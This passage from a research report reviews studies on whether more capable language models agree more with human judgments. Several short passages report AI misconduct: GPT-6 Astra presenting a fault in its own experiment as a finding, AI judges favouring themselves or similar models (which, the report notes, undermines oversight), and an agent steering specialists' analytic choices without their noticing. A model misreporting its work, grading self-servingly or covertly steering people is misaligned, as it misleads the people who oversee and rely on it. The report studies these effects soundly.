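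A year later, the hospital could instead ask the judges or the patients' families whether they still thought the decision was right. Experience might make their answers wiser, but the answers would still be judgments that people could disagree about.

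## Whether more capable models agree with people more

Many of the models in the studies above are now old, and their successors are more capable, which here means that they do far better on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tests. If more capable models agree with people more, the low figures from older studies will soon be out of date. If they don't, a company that upgrades its model can't assume that the new one will agree more with its staff about pull requests or job applicants.

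### Reasons to expect more agreement

Much of the disagreement between models and people comes from the models' simple mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo approved buggy "if" statements, and MiniMax-M3 usually missed that a résumé lacked a required qualification. Competent reviewers would rarely disagree about such points, so a model that stopped making these mistakes would agree with them more often.

More capable models should also be better at predicting what people think. Language models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, so a model that predicts it better has presumably learned more about what the writers approve of. GPT-4.5 may have learned a lot this way, since its estimates of social norms came closer to the average American rating than any participant's own ratings did.

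If these arguments are right, agreement should rise with capability on most tasks. It should rise fastest on cases where competent people agree with one another, because a model that disagrees with all of them has probably made a mistake. It should level off on cases where people disagree.

### Reasons to expect no change, or less agreement

A model can predict people's verdicts without sharing them, as the example of the maintainer who refuses new dependencies showed. As models improve, they could therefore predict people's verdicts more accurately while their own verdicts stay as far from people's as before.

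A model's verdicts also depend on how its developer trained it to behave after it learned to predict text. Llama 3.1 acquired its biases towards inaction and towards answering "no" during this later training, without getting any larger. If this training matters more than capability, two equally capable models from different companies could judge very differently, and a new version of a model could score higher on tests but agree with people less.

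A model that judges better than people won't repeat their mistakes. Whether this lowers agreement depends on how many of those mistakes a weaker model shared. Suppose a maintainer gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 pull requests. The table shows how many of her verdicts a model would match if it were right on 70 and if it were right on all 100.

| The weaker model's mistakes | Verdicts matched when right on 70 | Verdicts matched when right on 100 |
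|---|---|---|
| Include all 20 of the maintainer's mistakes | 90 | 80 |
| Have nothing to do with the maintainer's mistakes | about 62 | 80 |

A model that had learned to imitate maintainers, errors included, would agree with them less as it improved, while one that had learned from test results would agree with them more. This argument implies that when a very good model still disagrees with people, later evidence should mostly favour the model. The interview-scoring tool predicted applicants' careers better than recruiters did, but it isn't a good example of this, since it was built on a small, old language model and its lead therefore owed little to general capability. For ethical dilemmas, nobody can use later evidence to count mistakes.

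### Moral dilemmas and model size

The best evidence for rising agreement comes from the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. Takemoto tested model configurations ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each configuration judged 10,000 dilemmas, or 5,000 if it reasoned before answering. Larger models usually had profiles closer to the human one, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance across all 75 configurations. The fitted curve was:

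distance = constant × size^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times as large cuts its distance from people by about 21% (10^(−0.10) = 0.79). To halve the distance, a model would have to be about 1,000 times as large (2^(1/0.10) = 2^10). The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, so the true multiple could be from about 300 to 6,000. The largest model in the study was about 3,700 times the size of the smallest, but on the curve it is only 56% closer to people.

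Size explained half of the variation in distance (an R-squared of 0.50, with both on logarithmic scales), so models of similar size could still differ a good deal. Large models differed less from one another than small ones did, though Takemoto judged this by eye from a graph. He suggests that large models may be converging on a shared moral outlook or may simply answer more consistently.

Takemoto calls the relationship a scaling law, by analogy with the curves that describe how larger models get better at predicting text. That may be premature, because a curve on which the distance falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size fitted almost as well, with an R-squared of 0.47. The two R-squared values aren't strictly comparable, because one measures the fit to the distance and the other the fit to its logarithm. The data show that distance falls slowly as size grows, but the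 shape of the curve is too uncertain to predict the distance for much larger models.

Reasoning before answering also brought models closer to people, but it mainly helped small ones. Takemoto's regression lets the benefit of reasoning vary with size, and its coefficients imply the following changes:

| Model size, in billions of parameters | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in distance from people with reasoning | −30% | −20% | −9% | +4% |

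The increase for the largest models is too small to distinguish from no change. The same coefficients imply that making a model ten times as large cuts the distance by about 24% without reasoning and about 14% with it. At the slower rate, a model would have to be around 60,000 times as large to halve the distance. That estimate is very rough, but it suggests that the overall figure of 21% is too optimistic for models that reason.

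Once the regression included size, a model's release date added nothing (p = 0.76). When it also included reasoning, models were about 8% further from people for each later year of release, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% closer to 20% further. About 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could easily have missed a gradual improvement over a longer period.

Outsiders estimated the sizes of the proprietary GPT and Claude models, because the developers don't publish them. Some models also appear twice, with reasoning switched on and off, so the 75 configurations are fewer than 75 independent cases. It is also unclear why the smallest models differed from people. A model that answered at random would have all nine effects near zero and so would be far from people, but only because it had no consistent priorities. Part of the trend may therefore occur because larger models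 follow the dilemmas better, rather than because they have come to share people's values.

### Summaries of public opinion

Larger models also agreed with people more in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), though never closely. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own opinion, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. They also compared it with a second summary. The models being tested saw the same question, opinion and summaries as each person, and followed the same instructions.

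The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did badly on every quality, and larger ones did better. But no model's correlation with the human verdicts exceeded 0.4 on any quality. When models judged single summaries, the highest correlations were about 0.30 to 0.35, for representing the person's opinion and for suitability for policy. Correlations were mostly lower when models compared two summaries, although one reached about 0.37 for informativeness.

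Each of those human verdicts came from one person, so there is no baseline for how well another person with a similar opinion would have matched it, and a correlation of 0.35 might be respectable. However, the researchers also trained a small judge model on 3,600 of the human verdicts and tested it on the other 900. Its correlation, averaged over the four qualities, was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far more capable by any ordinary measure.

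The small judge did have a considerable advantage. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers split the ratings between training and test sets at random instead of by summary. The judge had therefore almost certainly trained on other people's ratings of the summaries in its test, and could do well partly by learning which summaries people liked. An employer could give a judge a similar advantage by training it on past ratings, but the small judge's result is weaker evidence of how it would do on summaries that nobody has rated yet.

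### What people and models want from AI

*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent relationship between models' capability and their agreement with people. The study compared how 75 models and 376 people rated the importance of six qualities in an AI system: performance, adaptability, benefit to society, ethical responsibility, the way it relates to people, and agency (the power to direct itself). It gave each model a fidelity score, which is higher if the model's ratings follow the same pattern as people's average ratings and differ from one another by similar amounts.

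| Judge | Release date | Fidelity to people's average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 0.575 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.562 |
| Median person | | 0.317 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.313 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.293 |

Some newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did well, so fidelity didn't simply fall over time. Models whose names suggest speed or small size, such as "mini" and "Flash", averaged 0.411. Models sold as premium averaged 0.334, and those labelled as reasoning models averaged 0.299.

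Most of the low-scoring models still put the six qualities in roughly the order people did. Among the quarter of models with the lowest fidelity, the average similarity in pattern was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. They scored low because they exaggerated the differences between qualities. On average they rated agency 8.9 points below the other qualities, compared with 5.5 points for the quarter with the highest fidelity. Larger models exaggerated in a similar way in the repeat of the Moral Machine, where they applied people's preferences almost without exception.

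Lau and colleagues suggest the training that makes models sound sharper and more confident may also exaggerate the models' priorities. This is a hypothesis, because they compared finished models and couldn't vary the training.

Despite its low score, GPT-5 was about as far from the average as the median person was, so its judgments weren't unusual by human standards. The older models were closer to the average than most individuals are, but Lau and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are more human than people. The ratings also concern AI in general rather than particular cases. Developers may take particular care over what their models say about AI and its independence, so a model's answers here could be a poor guide to how it would judge a job applicant.

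### Whether an argument changes someone's mind

Newer models did slightly better at a much harder task in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026). The task came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 replies that had earned the mark with replies to the same posts that hadn't. Eight models read each reply separately, played the person who wrote the post, and answered whether the reply had changed their view.

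Cohen's kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% however easily a model gives way, and the kappas translate directly into accuracy:

accuracy = 0.5 + kappa / 2

GPT-4o-mini was therefore right about 54% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 59%. With roughly 6,000 verdicts from each model, the five-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is small for two models so far apart in capability.

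This test also has no human baseline, and other readers might have done little better. Readers can't tell from a reply what the poster had already heard or how stubborn they were feeling. Some replies without a mark may also have persuaded the poster later in the conversation, so GPT-5.5's 59% may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

In a second version of the test, the models acted as observers and predicted whether a reply would change the poster's view. This helps show whether models are better at predicting people's judgments than at making the same judgments themselves. All eight models were more sceptical than in the first version. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had wrongly called 37.6% of all the replies persuasive and 8.0% unpersuasive. As an observer, it mostly made the opposite mistake, wrongly calling 8.6% persuasive and 38.2% unpersuasive. Its total error rate barely changed,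 from 45.6% to 46.8%, so asking this model to predict the poster's reaction did not improve its match with people.

The models also responded to different features of the replies than people did. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while the models preferred replies that shared more words with the original post. Purely emotional appeals succeeded with people about 42% of the time and with models about 24%, although there were only around 60 such replies. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters.

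### Whether models are converging on people or on one another

That pattern could become stronger as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more similar. Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the researchers used a similarity measure that works like Cohen's kappa but calculates the expected agreement from the models' accuracy.

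If two models each got 80% of a set of four-option questions right and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agreed on 80%, their similarity would be (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The published measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

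The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty doesn't explain the trend, because harder questions made little difference to similarity.

Nine models also judged other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model had got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The effect of similarity was weaker for larger judges but didn't disappear.

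Goel and colleagues tested no people, and their questions had right answers, so the trend doesn't show that better models judge less like people. Two models could become more alike because both were getting closer to people. But the trend does make agreement among models an even weaker substitute for agreement with people, and it makes a panel of leading models less useful.

### What current models show

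Almost all of the models in these studies now have successors. Some evidence on current models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests whether AI can do its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that called for judgement.

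A capable model can misjudge its own work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then treated the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its experiment.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a further round in November met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. These results are people's judgments of the models' work, so they don't show how often the models' own judgments would match people's.

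Self-preference bears more directly on how models judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Some of that preference may be justified, since a stronger model's work is more likely to be the best of those compared.

### Why the results differ

Newer models tend to be larger, score higher on benchmarks and reason before answering, which is partly why it is hard to tell which of these traits affects agreement with people. When a company replaces a small 2024 model with a large 2026 one that reasons before answering, the new model has probably also had different training in how to behave. If it agrees with recruiters more, any of these changes could be the cause. A regression like Takemoto's can separate their effects only if the sample includes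 enough exceptions, such as large old models and small new ones. In Lau and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning models had the lowest average fidelity, but they also differed from the other models in other ways, so the result doesn't show that reasoning lowered fidelity.

Closely matched pairs are easier to interpret. Running one model with reasoning on and off isolates the effect of reasoning. Comparing two sizes from the same family comes close to isolating the effect of size. In Lau and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 4B had a fidelity of 0.469, compared with 0.302 for the larger Gemma 3 12B. This single pair shows only that the overall trend in Takemoto's dilemmas doesn't hold for every model and task.

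Capability isn't a single quantity either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software alone. A researcher testing whether more capable models agree more with maintainers would have to decide which of the two was more capable. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166 rather than 164, so a two-point lead means little.

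The choice of measure can reverse a result. Suppose people weight three features of a job application as shown below, in percentage points, and a small and a large model judge the same applications.

| Judge | Experience | Skills | Degree | Distance from people | Cosine similarity to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 15 | 5 | | |
| Small model | 15 | 20 | 5 | 16 | 0.90 |
| Large model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 34 | 1.00 |

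The large model has the same priorities as people but applies them twice as strongly. Its cosine similarity to people is therefore perfect, but its distance from them is greater than that of the small model, which puts skills ahead of experience. Lau and colleagues' fidelity score combines pattern and distance, and exaggeration lowered the scores of many of the leading models.

Measurement can't be the whole explanation, because Takemoto also used distance and found that larger models did better. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. Greater capability would have helped Takemoto's smallest models follow a crash involving several characters. Lau and colleagues' task only required ratings of six qualities, and nearly all their models could already rank these in the same order as people. Once a model can do a task, it makes fewer mistakes that greater capability could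 fix, and the remaining differences may depend more on how its developer trained it. The results for opinion summaries also fit this explanation. The smallest models did worst, but training on human verdicts seems to have helped more than size did.

Code review fits less well with the hopeful view that capability removes disagreements by removing mistakes. On commit messages and code summaries, the three leading models tested by He and colleagues fell furthest short of matching people where people were unanimous, even if the way the items were chosen exaggerated the gap. If the hopeful view were right, the models should have been closest to people there. METR's estimate that models were improving faster at passing tests than at winning maintainers' approval would also count against this view, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

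The evidence therefore supports the view that more capable models agree with people more, but only to a limited extent. Very small models agree with people less than large ones do, at least on moral dilemmas and opinion summaries. Among models that can already do the task, greater capability has brought small gains in agreement on some measures and none on others. More capable models may predict public opinion better, but that doesn't show that their own verdicts are closer to people's, because few of these studies tested both on the same cases.

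### When people move towards the model

Agreement could also rise because people change their minds. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (the study of what causes what) analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the specialists' knowledge. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time.

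The effect on the policy recommendation itself was less clear. A separate coin toss set the agent's preference there, and that preference shifted the specialists' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the earlier choices had already shaped the analysis behind the recommendation.

Most of the specialists seemed unaware of how much the agent had influenced them. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

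These specialists' choices would have agreed closely with the agent's whichever way the coins had landed. The same could happen in code review or hiring as more maintainers and recruiters work with AI every day. If more capable models are also more persuasive, agreement would rise with capability even if the models' verdicts came no closer to what people would have decided alone. To tell whether this is happening, researchers need verdicts from people who judged the cases before seeing a model's verdict.
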